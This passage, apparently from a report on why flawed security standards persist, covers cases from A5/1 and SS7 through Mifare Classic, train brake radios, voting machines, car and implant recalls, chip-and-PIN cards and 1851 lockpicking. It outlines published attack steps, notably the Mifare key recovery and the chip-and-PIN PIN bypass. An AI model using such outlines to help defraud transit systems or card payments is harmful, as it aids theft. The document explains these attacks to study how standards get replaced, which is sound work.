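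Phones also remain vulnerable after operators upgrade their masts, because they still accept A5/1 if a mast selects it. On 2G, A5/1 and A5/3 use the same key, so an attacker with a fake mast can make a phone use A5/1, find the key, and read calls that the real network encrypted with A5/3. Web encryption has the same fallback problem, but mobile operators can't remove A5/1 from phones they don't control.

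The industry had already removed a worse cipher, A5/2, a version deliberately weakened for export. A very fast attack broke it in 2003, and standard-setters barred it from new phones a few years later. Removing it was much easier because every phone with A5/2 also had A5/1, so nobody lost service.

A5/1 will disappear when 2G does, and operators choose that date mostly for reasons other than security. AT&T closed its American 2G network in January 2017 because it wanted the frequencies for newer services. British operators have promised to close theirs by 2033, 23 years after the demonstration in Berlin. Many lift alarms, electricity meters and emergency-call units in cars can't use anything newer, and they often stay in use much longer than phones. Since 2021 Android has had a setting that stops a phone from connecting to 2G, but it's off by default on most phones.

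### SS7: filters instead of a successor

Telephone companies use Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) to tell one another where a customer is and where to send that person's calls and texts. It dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when few companies had access, and it has no way to check who sent a message. Many more companies can now buy or rent access.

In December 2014 Nohl and another German researcher, Tobias Engel, separately showed how someone with access to SS7 could intercept calls and texts. Engel had shown six years earlier how to track a phone's location. In January 2017 thieves used SS7 to empty the bank accounts of some German customers of O2-Telefónica. They tricked the victims into revealing their banking passwords, then redirected the texts containing the one-time codes needed for transfers. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported the thefts that May, and the operator confirmed them.

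Operators responded with filters. For example, a foreign network rarely has a good reason to request the location of a customer who is at home, so the home operator can block the request. Each operator can do this alone, and customers don't need new phones. The filters work less well when customers are abroad, because a forged message can then look just like a genuine one. Many banks also protected customers by sending codes through an app.

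Both remedies reduced the pressure to replace SS7, much as browser makers' patches against BEAST reduced the pressure to replace the weak use of CBC. SS7 still connects 2G and 3G networks in 2026, and its 4G counterpart, Diameter, also relies heavily on operators trusting one another. In 2024, the US communications regulator was still asking carriers what they had done about the weaknesses in both protocols.

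Outsiders can't easily check how well the filters work. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (Gegenhuber, 2026) describes cellular networks as among the hardest parts of the internet to measure independently. Wi-Fi calling is an exception because phones connect to their operator over the internet, so researchers can test the operator's server from anywhere.

A phone and a mobile operator's server agree on a secret key by a method called Diffie-Hellman, whose strength depends on the size of the numbers involved. In 2015, researchers estimated that a state could break the version with 1,024-bit numbers. The mobile standard, which had recommended that version until 2011, prohibited it in 2016. But *Diffie-Hellman Picture Show* (Gegenhuber, Holzbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that most operators still accepted numbers shorter than 2,048 bits. When a phone chose a weak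 option although both sides supported a stronger one, only 42% of operators asked it to upgrade.

Many of these servers already supported the stronger options, and their operators could presumably have switched off the weak ones, so old hardware explains little of this. Gegenhuber and colleagues blame the lack of any set procedure for retiring old algorithms. They also found that 13 operators with about 140 million customers all used the same ten private keys because of one equipment maker's mistake. That mistake defeated the encryption, although the standard itself was not at fault.

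### Mifare Classic: cards that expire and gates that don't

The Mifare Classic, a contactless card from 1994, opened ticket gates and office doors around the world. NXP, the Dutch company that sold it, kept the card's cipher secret. The key has 48 bits, so a machine that tests a billion keys a second could try them all in a little over three days.

Researchers soon found something much faster. In December 2007 Nohl and Henryk Plötz described how they had reconstructed much of the cipher from photographs of the chip's circuits. A team at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out the whole design, demonstrated a copied card in March 2008, and published its attack that October, after NXP had tried and failed to stop it in court. The attack works like this:

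1. The attacker holds a device that imitates a card near a genuine reader, such as a ticket gate, and records one or two attempts to log in.
2. The cipher computes its output from only every second bit of its internal memory. The attacker can therefore work on the two halves separately, which leaves far fewer possibilities to try.
3. Once the attacker knows the internal state, running the cipher backwards gives the secret key. An ordinary computer does this in under a second.
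4. With the key, the attacker can copy a passenger's card or restore their own to an earlier, higher balance.

A transport company could respond by issuing better cards, but the gates had to accept both kinds until the old ones were gone. NXP offered a card, Mifare Plus, that behaves like the Classic until the operator has upgraded all its readers, then switches to AES. London began issuing cards with a stronger chip around the end of 2009, and its gates kept accepting the old ones.

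The Netherlands was introducing a national travel card based on the Mifare Classic, and went ahead with it. In January 2011 a Dutch journalist showed that travellers could add credit for free with a cheap reader and software from the internet. Later that year the company behind the card began issuing a version with a different chip. The new chip imitated the Mifare Classic so that existing gates would accept it, but it lacked some of the old chip's weaknesses.

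Dutch cards expired after about five years, so the last of the original type should have gone by around 2016. An expiry date makes the decline much steeper than in the model, because it removes every old card by a known day. The readers have no expiry date, so the new Dutch card had to be compatible with them. The company could also wait because its central computers checked each card's balance against their own records and could block a suspicious card, so a cheat gained a few free journeys at most.

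The Mifare Classic remained in use elsewhere for much longer. In 2023 four teenagers explained at the DEF CON hacker conference how they had put any balance they liked on Boston's transit cards, which still used the chip 15 years after the Nijmegen attack. In March 2024 researchers disclosed that they could open some three million hotel doors fitted with Saflok locks, many of which used Mifare Classic key cards. The maker had begun its upgrade the previous November, and hotels had updated or replaced about 36% of the locks by the disclosure. The work was slow because staff had to visit each lock and hotels had to replace key cards and front-desk equipment.

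### The train brake link

An American freight train has a radio unit called an end-of-train device on its last wagon, which replaced the guard's van. The device reports to a unit in the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes on command. The Association of American Railroads (AAR) maintains the protocol the two units use to communicate.

The protocol does not authenticate commands. Each message carries a checksum for detecting transmission errors, but anyone who knows the format can compute a valid one. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, an attacker with a software-defined radio could therefore send brake commands that stop the train suddenly or cause the brakes to fail. CISA lists all versions of the protocol as affected.

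Neil Smith, a security researcher, found the weakness in 2012 and reported it with the help of a US government team for industrial systems. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* recounts that he later learned somebody had already told the AAR about it in 2005. According to Smith, the AAR refused to accept that the problem was real unless it was demonstrated in real life. TechSpot's *US rail industry still exposed to decade-old hacking threat, experts warn* reports his claim that the AAR also refused to authorise the test.

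The dispute became public in January 2016, when the *Boston Review* published an article based largely on Smith's account. Tom Farmer, the AAR's head of security, said the article was full of inaccuracies and that no network attack had ever derailed a freight train. He also said that railways did allow independent testing and had worked with a national laboratory for almost five years, though he wouldn't name it. *Railroad Association Denies Smart Train Cyber Vulnerabilities* (Morris, 2016) reports these answers, which concerned railway networks in general and don't show that anyone had tested the brake link.

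Eric Reuter found the same weakness independently in 2018 and presented the technical details at DEF CON. According to Smith, the AAR again took no action. Smith resubmitted his report in 2024. CISA published its advisory on 10 July 2025, 13 years after Smith discovered the weakness and 20 years after the first report.

Smith and CISA still disagree about the danger. Smith says that equipment costing less than $500 could trigger the brakes from very far away and that an attacker could shut down the national railway system. Chris Butera of CISA told SecurityWeek that widespread attacks are unlikely because an attacker would need access to the tracks, deep knowledge of the protocol and special equipment. CISA knows of no attack on the American system. In Poland in 2023, however, someone stopped 20 trains by broadcasting a stop command over an unencrypted radio channel. The Polish system is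 different but had much the same weakness, and the incident shows that people will exploit such a flaw when they have a motive.

A replacement is now planned. In April 2025, three months before the advisory, the railway radio maker Ondas (2025) announced that the AAR had chosen a new protocol that Ondas had helped to develop. The company estimated that railways would have to upgrade more than 25,000 locomotives and about 45,000 end-of-train devices, beginning in 2026. Ondas hopes to sell the equipment, which is a reason to treat its figures with some caution.

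The AAR made its choice before the advisory came out, so the advisory can't have caused it, although CISA's contacts with the AAR after Smith's new report may have helped. The railways may well have wanted new radios anyway. Work on the new protocol had been under way since 2020, and the announcement is mainly about better communication on longer trains, with security as one of several benefits.

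A public demonstration might have shortened the delay, because it would have met the AAR's stated objection, as EFF's machine did for DES. It could have been done safely at MxV Rail, an AAR subsidiary that tests railway equipment, where Ondas demonstrated its own radios. One test of the old link on a closed track could have shown in 2013 whether the attack worked. Without the AAR's permission, though, a researcher could only have tried it on a working train, which would have been dangerous and probably criminal.

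Even after a successful test, the industry would have had to write a new protocol and replace some 70,000 devices. If the test had led to a specification by 2016 and every unit bought since then had been secure, about 40% of the old devices would have remained in 2025 (with L = 10), instead of all of them. That's a large improvement, but it assumes that the AAR would have acted once it had no technical objection left. VeriSign acted within hours in that situation, but the AAR's members would have had to pay for new radios.

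Updating the existing units doesn't seem to be an option. Siemens, one of the makers, says the flaw is in the protocol and it currently plans no software fix. Many trains will remain exposed during the upgrade, because a secure link needs new equipment at both ends. If 10% of locomotives and 10% of end-of-train devices are still old and railways pair them at random, 19% of trains have at least one old unit. Some equipment is easier to fix. Makers of American lorries have been able to update a vulnerable brake controller through safety recalls, according to The Trucker's *NMFTA research finds Bendix EC80 safety recalls also address critical cybersecurity vulnerabilities*.

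### Devices whose maker has gone

Unlike the standards described so far, many cheap connected devices, such as cameras and smart plugs, no longer have anyone responsible for them because their makers have closed or lost interest. Owners often control these devices through a phone app, and both the device and the app keep working after the updates stop.

Kang and colleagues examined 61,500 Android apps of this kind. Google's app store no longer offered 54,886 of them, and the makers of the other 6,614 had not updated them for at least two years. The team found software components with publicly known flaws in 73.6% of the apps. It examined the apps' code without attacking any devices, so these are possible weaknesses. In a sample of 100 apps that the team's software had classified as device apps, 33 were something else.

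One smart-home app in the study received its last update in April 2020 and contained a component with a critical flaw. A corrected version of that component had been available since July 2019, so the maker left the flaw in place for nine months while still working on the app, and it remained after updates stopped.

Abandoned apps also have a problem that a better encryption standard would not solve. They send data to web addresses written into their code, and when the maker stops paying for an address, anyone can register it. The new owner can get a valid certificate, and the app will then encrypt the household's data and send it to them. Every app in the study contained at least one address that Kang and colleagues class as at risk, though that category includes addresses that no longer respond.

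The study counted apps, so the number of devices involved is uncertain. It cites another team that found more than two million devices in active use after their makers had ended support, including nearly 300,000 whose apps had been abandoned for five years.

Abandonment also casts doubt on the most optimistic column of the renewal table, which assumes that an update reaches 80% of devices. Suppose makers issue updates for five years after each sale, and owners replace a tenth of their devices every year. In a stable market, only 39% of the devices in use are then less than five years old and can still receive an update. The update brings each milestone forward by five years instead of 16, and the old standard takes 41 years instead of 30 to fall below 1%.

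## Changes forced by regulators or liability: voting machines, cars, implants and bank cards

Authorities can ban a voting machine, press for the recall of a car or refuse to approve an implant, and card networks can change who pays for fraud. Several of these bodies acted after public demonstrations of security flaws, in one case within three days. The fastest responses dealt with particular products, while new rules for a whole industry took years.

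The table gives the time from each demonstration to the response. It doesn't show that the one caused the other.

| Demonstration | Who could act | Response | Time | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch voting machines, October 2006 | Minister, courts | No approved machines left | 362 days | National rules |
| The same attack, put before a German court | Constitutional Court | Paperless machines ruled unconstitutional | 2 years 5 months | National rules |
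| California's own tests, 2007 | Secretary of state | Strict conditions on use | 2 weeks | Products |
| Indian voting machines, April 2010 | Election Commission, Supreme Court | Machines kept, paper slips added | 3 years 5 months | Design of the machines |
| DEF CON, July 2017 | Virginia's election board | Paperless machines banned | 6 weeks | All products of one type |
| Jeep, July 2015 | Maker, US road-safety agency | Recall | 3 days | Product |
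| Jeep, July 2015 | UN forum on vehicle rules | Cybersecurity regulation | Almost 5 years | International rules |
| Defibrillator, March 2008 | US medical regulator, Congress | Law on device security | Almost 15 years | National rules |
| St. Jude implants, August 2016 | Maker, US medical regulator | Pacemaker update | 1 year | Product |
| Chip-and-PIN cards, February 2010 | Card networks, banks | Extra checks by banks | No common date | Standard kept |

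### The Dutch machines and the secret ballot

The voting machines at issue recorded votes only in their own memory. They could print the totals, but nobody could check them against anything the voters had seen. The Dutch government had promoted such machines since 1994, and its technical rules of 1997 mainly covered reliability, such as what happens in a power cut. Jacobs and Pieters (2009), in *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands*, point out that the rules' security section didn't mention recounts.

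In 2006 the activist Rop Gonggrijp and his group obtained some ES3B voting machines, made by the Dutch company Nedap. Gonggrijp and Hengeveld report in *Studying the Nedap/Groenendaal ES3B voting computer* that 90% of Dutch voters used this model. On 4 October, seven weeks before a general election, the group showed on national television that someone with brief access could swap the program chips and make the machine miscount. They had also programmed it to play chess, to show that it was an ordinary computer.

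Their other main finding was that the display gave off radio signals. One large party had an accented letter in its name, which made the display change its refresh rate, so someone with a radio receiver could tell when a voter chose that party.

Dutch law required a secret ballot but not a verifiable count, so only the radio signals gave the minister clear legal grounds to act. Miscounting sounds like the more serious flaw, because it could change a result without anyone noticing. The minister dealt with it by ordering seals and chips that nobody could reprogram. Pieters, in *Combatting electoral traces*, calls this questionable, because the activists had replaced the chips, not reprogrammed them.

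The intelligence service then measured the machines' radio signals. It could pick up the Nedap machines from about five metres and a rival touch-screen machine, made by Sdu, from 40 metres. Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended approval of the Sdu machine first, although the Nedap machine was the one that had been shown on television. The suspension affected about 10% of voters.

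In September 2007 an advisory commission recommended that voters use a machine that only prints a ballot, which they would check and put in a box. *Netherlands* (2013), an account by NDI, an American organisation that supports elections abroad, reports that a district court withdrew approval of the Nedap machines on 1 October, in a case the activists had brought that March. It adds that three weeks later the 1997 rules were no longer in force, so nobody could approve a new machine.

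The ballot printer failed because of the radio signals. The minister had called the five-metre range of the Nedap's signals an acceptable risk, and officials made five metres the limit for future machines. A prototype with enough shielding to meet that limit weighed about 100 kg. Each printer would also have needed a 25-minute test every two years. The company that designed the test estimated that one laboratory could check 10,000 printers in 50 weeks. But 10,000 tests take about 4,200 hours, or two years of 40-hour weeks, so a laboratory testing one printer at a time would have had to start again as soon as it finished.

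In May 2008 the Dutch government chose voting by paper and pencil because a secure machine would cost a lot and add too little, IT World Canada reported. In 2016 the lower house of parliament voted down a bill to revive electronic voting, according to a later update to cyberwar.nl (2015).

The demonstration almost certainly caused this. Ireland had already decided not to use the Nedap machines it had bought, but when Dutch politicians asked about that, their government answered that everything was fine. The decision was also much easier because paper needed no development and some districts had already gone back to it for the 2006 election. Jacobs and Pieters, however, attribute much of the activists' success to legal threats and skilful publicity, and the case might have gone more slowly without the accented letter.

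### A German ruling that did not depend on the attack

About two million Germans voted on similar Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election. Two people challenged the use of the machines. One objection was dated 15 October 2005, almost a year before the Dutch broadcast. Parliament rejected both challenges in December 2006, accepting the interior ministry's view that manipulation was possible in theory but hardly conceivable in practice.

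The challengers then took their case to the Federal Constitutional Court, where the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association that had worked with the Dutch group, described the 2006 tests. The club said an experienced person could swap a machine's storage medium in about a minute, according to the court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009).

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the use of the machines unconstitutional because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge. It left open whether the machines met the technical requirements. Even a perfectly secure machine would have failed if it kept votes only in its memory, and in the court's view official testing could not make up for the lack of public checking. The court let the 2005 result stand because it saw no sign of tampering (*Use of voting computers in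 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional*, 2009).

The Dutch demonstration can't have started the German case, and the judges could have reached the same result without it. The demonstration may have made them more suspicious of software, since they stressed how hard software fraud is to detect. The ruling still allows machines that leave a record voters can check. But according to the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines*, the 2005 federal election was the last in which voting machines were an option.

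### California and Virginia: tests by the authority itself

California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, arranged the attack on the state's voting machines herself. She announced a review of all approved systems when she took office in January 2007, according to an order from her office. University computer scientists worked on the review from 31 May to 20 July. State law allowed Bowen to withdraw approval from any system she found "defective or otherwise unacceptable", according to a second order from her office.

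Two weeks after the tests ended, Bowen withdrew approval from the systems of three makers and reapproved them with conditions. EFF reported that each polling place could have only one touch-screen machine made by Diebold or Sequoia, and that officials had to check by hand all the votes from any machine that crashed. A fourth maker, ES&S, agreed to take part too late for the scientists to test one of its systems. Bowen withdrew approval from that system and restored it, with conditions, the following January, according to the California Secretary of State's list of decisions.

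This was the opposite of the dispute over train brakes, because Bowen controlled both the test and the decision. Nobody had to embarrass her into acting, and the makers could contest her conclusions but couldn't say that nobody had tried the attack.

Virginia tried three approaches in ten years. A 2007 law stopped localities from buying more paperless machines but let them keep those they had. When Edgardo Cortés took charge of the state's elections seven years later, about 114 of the 133 localities still used them, according to his *Congressional Election Security Task Force Testimony* (Cortés, 2017). At most 19 localities had switched in that time. In the renewal model used earlier for equipment, that rate corresponds to a machine lifetime of at least 45 years. Localities had to pay for replacements, and the legislature refused the governor's request for $28 million to help them.

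After problems in the 2014 election, Virginia's Department of Elections found that one voting machine model, the WINVote, had its wireless network switched on. The network still used WEP, the broken Wi-Fi standard. When the state's IT agency tested the model, an employee with no experience of voting equipment manipulated a machine from an office down the hall. Virginia banned the WINVote 55 days before the June 2015 primary. About 30 localities had no money set aside for new machines, but they replaced it in time because sellers had machines in stock and offered favourable terms.

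The third approach came after DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, let visitors attack voting machines in July 2017. Someone there posted the password for a system Virginia still used. According to the Virginia Association of Counties' *State Board of Elections Decertifies DRE Voting Machines*, reports from the conference prompted the state to review its remaining paperless machines.

The IT agency got four of the five types of machine and would not vouch for results from any of them. The maker of the fifth refused to supply one. On 8 September, six weeks after the conference opened, the state banned all five types with immediate effect. Election Academy's *Virginia Decertifies DRE Machines* (2017) reproduces the state's press release, which puts the number of localities using them at 22. Cortés put it at about 30. All the localities had new equipment by 24 October.

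DEF CON seems to have brought an existing deadline forward. Virginia had already passed a law to remove the machines by 2020, according to WhoWhatWhy's *Virginia Says "No" to Touchscreen Voting*. The state had also acted as quickly when it banned the WINVote after a test that no outsider had watched. The conference probably mattered because it made officials test machines that localities had been using for well over a decade.

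In both American states, counties could buy scanners for paper ballots without waiting for a new standard. Until 2021, the voluntary national guidelines for voting machines didn't require a record that could expose a software error.

### India kept its machines

Gonggrijp also took part in an attack on India's voting machines, which the team published in April 2010. *Security Analysis of India's Electronic Voting Machines*, by Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, describes their study of a machine from an anonymous source. They built a substitute display that showed false totals and a small clip-on device that altered the stored votes. The head of the election authority had called the machines "infallible" and "perfect", according to Princeton CITP's *India's Electronic Voting Machines Have Security Problems*. Four months after publication, police arrested Hari Prasad, one of the researchers,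 according to Princeton CITP's *Electronic Voting Researcher Arrested Over Anonymous Source*.

India kept its voting machines but added a paper record. In October 2013 its Supreme Court told the Election Commission to introduce, in stages, printers that show each voter a paper slip, and every polling station had one by the 2019 general election. A politician who wanted a paper record had brought the case. The researchers' work probably helped him, but parties that lost elections had also been complaining about the machines for years. In 2024 the court refused to order a return to paper ballots.

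So having an alternative ready isn't enough to get a broken system replaced. Indian officials knew how to run a paper election, but they owned more than a million voting machines and had adopted them partly because gangs used to stuff ballot boxes. The Commission both ran the elections and defended the machines. Dutch activists could go to a court willing to withdraw the machines' approval, but no Indian court did that.

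### The Jeep: three days to a recall, five years to a rule

On 21 July 2015 *Wired* described how Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had taken over a Jeep Cherokee from a laptop while a reporter drove it on a motorway in St. Louis. They got into the entertainment system through its mobile connection, rewrote the software on a chip inside it, and used that chip to send commands to other parts of the car. They disabled the accelerator in traffic and later, in a car park, the brakes.

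The carmaker Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles on 24 July. The mobile operator Sprint also blocked the route the researchers had used, which protected cars even if their owners did nothing.

The company could move this fast because, like VeriSign with its MD5 certificates, it had already done the work. The researchers had warned it months earlier, and it had put an update on its website a few days before the article. That update was optional, and owners would have had to hear about it and then install it themselves or visit a dealer. The article led the company to issue a recall.

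The American road-safety agency can order a recall when a vehicle has a safety defect. Fiat Chrysler said it had found no defect and was acting out of caution, but it was in no position to contest a recall. The agency had held a public hearing on 2 July about the company's handling of 23 earlier recalls, and the company accepted a $105 million penalty for that handling the same month. A maker under less pressure from the agency might have taken longer to recall its vehicles.

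General Motors took longer, needing about five years to protect its cars fully. Academics had taken over one of them remotely in 2010 and published the method the next year without naming the make. The company had less experience of such problems and at first no easy way to update its cars, but it also faced no headlines, angry customers or recall. As with RapidSSL's forged certificate, naming the product seems to matter a great deal for getting a quick fix.

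None of this changed the Controller Area Network (CAN), the standard that had made the attack so damaging. CAN dates from the 1980s and carries messages between the parts of a car, with no way to check who sent them. Once Miller and Valasek controlled one chip on the network, they could imitate others. The recall closed their way in from outside, but CAN remained in use. Replacing it would have required new electronics throughout the car.

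In June 2020 the UN forum that sets vehicle rules adopted Regulation 155. It requires makers to manage the risk of cyberattacks over a vehicle's whole life and to show that they have done so for each vehicle type. It doesn't specify a replacement for CAN. The European Union has applied the regulation to new types since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because the old design didn't comply. Cars already on the road are exempt, so the share of cars covered grows only as fast as people replace old ones.

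There is little evidence that the Jeep attack led to this regulation, though people often say it did. The text doesn't name any attack. The group that drafted it began work at the end of 2016, which is consistent with a link, but by then other researchers had attacked a Tesla remotely, and carmakers wanted common rules for updating cars over the air.

The American response also counts against a strong link. The Jeep attack took place in the United States, and most of the recalled cars were there. Two senators introduced a bill on car security the day the article appeared, but Congress never passed it. The road-safety agency published non-binding advice in 2016. The United States is also not a party to the agreement under which Regulation 155 applies. If the demonstration had been the main cause, we would expect the strictest rule where it caused the most alarm. The demonstration may have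 helped in Europe and Japan, where governments approve each type of car before sale and could add cybersecurity to an existing check.

### Implants: when the fix carries its own risk

A defibrillator implanted in the chest gives the heart an electric shock when its rhythm becomes dangerous. In March 2008 a team of American academics and a cardiologist showed that they could use radio to read the patient's name from one, switch off its treatment and make it deliver a shock. They recorded its exchanges with the programming device that doctors use, found them unencrypted, and replayed altered commands. The defibrillator was not implanted in anyone at the time, and the attack worked only from a few centimetres away.

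The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States, did not order any changes. That was probably sensible, because a surgeon has to open the patient's chest to replace such an implant, with some risk of infection, and no one had ever attacked a patient in this way. The researchers themselves told patients to keep their devices.

The effect of a later demonstration is easier to trace. In August 2011 Jay Radcliffe, who has diabetes, showed that he could interfere with his own insulin pump. Two members of Congress then asked the government's auditors to look into wireless devices, and in 2012 the auditors told the FDA to consider deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The FDA issued nonbinding advice to device makers in October 2014, six and a half years after the defibrillator paper.

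In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters, which had bet that St. Jude Medical's shares would fall, claimed that attackers could crash St. Jude's pacemakers and defibrillators or drain their batteries. The claims came from MedSec, a security company that would share the profit if the shares fell. St. Jude denied the claims and sued.

Researchers at the University of Michigan found that one supposed crash could have been the normal behaviour of a device that wasn't connected to a heart, but consultants working for Muddy Waters supported the claims. Outsiders had little way to tell who was right, because neither side had published enough for anyone to repeat the tests.

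The FDA largely settled the matter. In January 2017 it confirmed a weakness in the bedside box that sends data from the implant to the doctor, and the company began updating these boxes over their network connection. In April the FDA reprimanded Abbott, which had bought St. Jude that January, for how the company had handled an outside security assessment from 2014 that had already pointed out weaknesses. The company had therefore known of problems for two years, but acted within five months once they were public and the regulator was involved.

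The pacemakers themselves had no update until August 2017, when the FDA approved one for 465,000 of them in the United States. Each patient had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. Based on earlier updates, the maker estimated a 0.003% risk of complete loss of function. At that rate, about 14 pacemakers would have failed if every patient had accepted the update, while there were no known attacks. The FDA told patients to discuss the update with their doctors. Many could reasonably have refused it, so continued use of the old version isn't a sign of neglect, unlike the continued acceptance of SSL 3 by web servers.

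Congress made security a condition of approval for medical devices in December 2022. Makers of new devices that can connect to the internet must now have a plan for handling security weaknesses, supply updates and list the software components they use. Since October 2023 the FDA has been able to refuse applications that lack this information. The law doesn't cover devices already on sale unless the maker applies for approval of a change.

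The 2008 demonstration was at most a distant cause of the law, because ransomware had disrupted many hospitals by 2022 and legislators had that in mind too. The insulin pump demonstration is more plausibly a cause, since it led to the auditors' report, which led to the FDA's advice. The law made parts of that advice compulsory more than eleven years after the demonstration.

### Bank cards: who pays for the fraud

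The magnetic stripe on a bank card holds fixed data, so a thief who copies the data can make a working duplicate. A chip uses a secret key that is very hard to extract to compute a new code for each purchase. European banks adopted chips years before American ones, and in Britain customers also had to enter a PIN.

In February 2010 Steven Murdoch, Ross Anderson and two colleagues at Cambridge University showed how to use a stolen chip card without knowing its PIN. The thief puts a small device between the card and the shop's terminal, and the attack goes as follows:

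1. The terminal sends the PIN that the thief has typed, which can be any four digits.
2. The device keeps this message from the card and answers that the PIN is correct.
3. The card never receives a PIN, so it proceeds as it would for a purchase with a signature.
4. The terminal records a purchase with a correct PIN, and the bank approves it.

This was a weakness in the standard, because the reply confirming the PIN carried no proof that it came from the card. British banks had often refused refunds when their records showed a correct PIN, arguing that the customer must have been careless. Customers could now respond that such a record might be false. In 2011 criminals in France built the attack into about 40 stolen cards and spent nearly €600,000 with them.

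No authority ordered a change to the standard. A bank can detect the attack by comparing the terminal's record of the purchase with the card's, so each bank could protect itself without new cards or terminals. As with the browser patches against BEAST, this workaround removed the pressure to replace the standard. Banks also had less reason to act quickly where they could make customers bear the loss.

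The United States moved to the same standard in 2015. American banks mostly issued chip cards without requiring a PIN, so the Cambridge attack hardly mattered there. The card networks mainly wanted to stop criminals from copying cards, and the chip still made that much harder.

Visa announced in August 2011 that it would change its rules on fraud on 1 October 2015, and the other large networks followed in 2012. Thieves took the details of 40 million cards from the retailer Target's tills in November and December 2013. In many accounts, this theft caused the American switch to chip cards, but it came 28 months after Visa's announcement, and the date didn't change.

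The Target breach may still have helped the move to chip cards. Target brought forward its own $100 million switch to chips, and in October 2014 President Obama ordered government payment cards to use them. Without the breach, shops might also have pressed harder for a delay. The 2015 cost estimate for a SHA-1 collision similarly protected another deadline from delay.

Visa's new rule changed who lost money when a criminal used a copied card in a shop. Until then the bank that had issued the card usually paid. A shop that bought chip terminals would have spent its own money to reduce the bank's losses. Banks, for their part, had little reason to issue chip cards while few shops could read them. After October 2015 the loss fell on whichever side had failed to upgrade:

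| Card | Shop's terminal | Who pays for a copied card |
|---|---|---|
| No chip | Stripe only | Bank |
| No chip | Reads chips | Bank |
| Chip | Stripe only | Shop, through its own bank |
| Chip | Reads chips | Bank |

Suppose a shop can upgrade its terminal for $1,000, and copied cards cause losses of $600 a year there. The upgrade would have saved the shop nothing under the old rule, but it pays for itself in 20 months under the new one. A café with losses of $20 a year would need 50 years to recover the $1,000, so it may sensibly keep its old terminal. Its losses could rise, however, because people with copied cards look for shops that still use the stripe.

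Senator Wyden's 2025 complaint about Microsoft concerned the same mismatch, since hospitals and their patients suffered most of the harm from a default setting that Microsoft controlled. Card networks could correct the mismatch in card payments by contract, without a new law or a court case, because every bank and shop that takes cards has to accept their rules.

Judging by Visa's counts, the liability date seems to have mattered more than the Target theft. In September 2015, almost two years after the theft, about 400,000 American shops accepted chip cards, fewer than one in ten. By the end of 2018, 3.1 million did, or about two thirds. Part of the increase came from shops that had installed terminals before the liability date and were waiting for the card industry to certify them, but they had presumably bought the terminals with that date in mind.

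The card networks gave petrol stations more time. Upgrading a pump can cost thousands of dollars, and at some stations it meant digging up the forecourt to lay new cables. The networks first set October 2017 as the date for pumps, then moved it to October 2020 and again to April 2021.

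## The costs of publishing a break: misuse, lawsuits and disclosure deadlines

The year after the Cambridge team published its attack on chip-and-PIN cards, criminals in France were using it. They may have found it independently, but critics of publication worry that criminals will use published attacks. People had the same argument about publishing weaknesses in door locks in 1851. Economists have since tried to calculate how long a researcher should wait before publishing.

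### The lock controversy of 1851

Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith, came to London for the Great Exhibition of 1851 on behalf of the lockmakers Day & Newell. He announced that every lock made in Britain up to then was easy to pick. On 22 July, while eleven people watched, he opened a Chubb lock on a strong-room door in Westminster in 25 minutes, then locked it again in seven. He had invited Chubb, but nobody from the firm came.

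The lock had six tumblers, small levers that each had to rise to a certain height before the bolt could move. Hobbs kept steady pressure on the bolt with a weighted tool. The tumbler that projected slightly further than the others took the strain and felt stiff. He lifted it until it came free, then looked for the next stiff one. The 2001 attack on WEP also found the secret one part at a time, which made it much faster than trying every key.

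Hobbs's harder target was a padlock that the firm of Bramah had displayed in its shop window for decades, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could make a tool to open it. He needed 51 hours, spread over 16 days. Bramah paid, but protested that nobody had watched him work and that he had screwed part of his apparatus to the surrounding wood, which a burglar couldn't do unnoticed to an iron door. The firm later added that the lock was forty years old and badly made, with iron parts instead of steel and a keyhole three times too large. In effect, it argued that the design was sound and that Hobbs had broken a faulty product.

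*Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (Hobbs and Dodd, 1853) reprints the firm's letters. It also reports that an engineer named Farey had described much the same attack before the Exhibition, but had added that it required an inaccuracy that "could not happen with Bramah's workmanship".

The treatise opens with a defence of publicity, which rests on four premises:

1. Criminals already know how to defeat the lock, or will be the first to use the knowledge.
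2. Owners don't know, so they learn more from publication than criminals do.
3. Owners who know about a weakness can protect themselves.
4. Public discussion leads makers to invent better locks.

Hobbs and Dodd mention the argument against publication only to call it a fallacy. Stated fairly, the argument is that many criminals don't know the method and couldn't have found it, and that publication saves them effort, especially once somebody makes a tool. Many owners never hear of the weakness or can't afford a new lock. A private warning would give the maker the same chance to improve the design.

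The breaks described so far support both sides on whether criminals already know the attacks that researchers publish. Flame's makers had their own way of finding MD5 collisions, so keeping the researchers' method secret would not have stopped them. However, the hackers who got into Ascension's hospital network used a technique that Medin had presented ten years earlier. Whether owners can protect themselves depends on the standard. A network administrator could switch off RC4, but a passenger could do nothing about the ticket gates that accepted the Mifare Classic. The claim that a private warning is enough looks weakest, because the American railways received private reports about their brake link in 2005 and 2012 and kept the protocol.

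Even Hobbs and Dodd withheld one method of attack. They write that a very skilful thief who got at Edmund Beckett Denison's new lock while it was open might be able to make a false key, by a method that "it is not advisable to publish". Denison offered to explain the remedy privately to manufacturers.

Chubb brought out three improved locks after the controversy. One used a barrel and a curtain that closed the keyhole around a picker's tools. Another inventor had patented that combination in 1846, before the demonstration. Remedies for several later standards also existed before their weaknesses were demonstrated.

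According to *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), the contests improved locks less than many had hoped. Much of the trade kept making warded locks, which have fixed obstacles instead of tumblers and can be bypassed with a simple hook. These stayed widespread throughout the century, especially in houses, because they were far cheaper. The contests were also a form of advertising, including for Hobbs, who sold locks. When Chubb's foreman picked one of Hobbs's locks in 1854, Hobbs replied that it was a cheap model whose flaw he had already made public.

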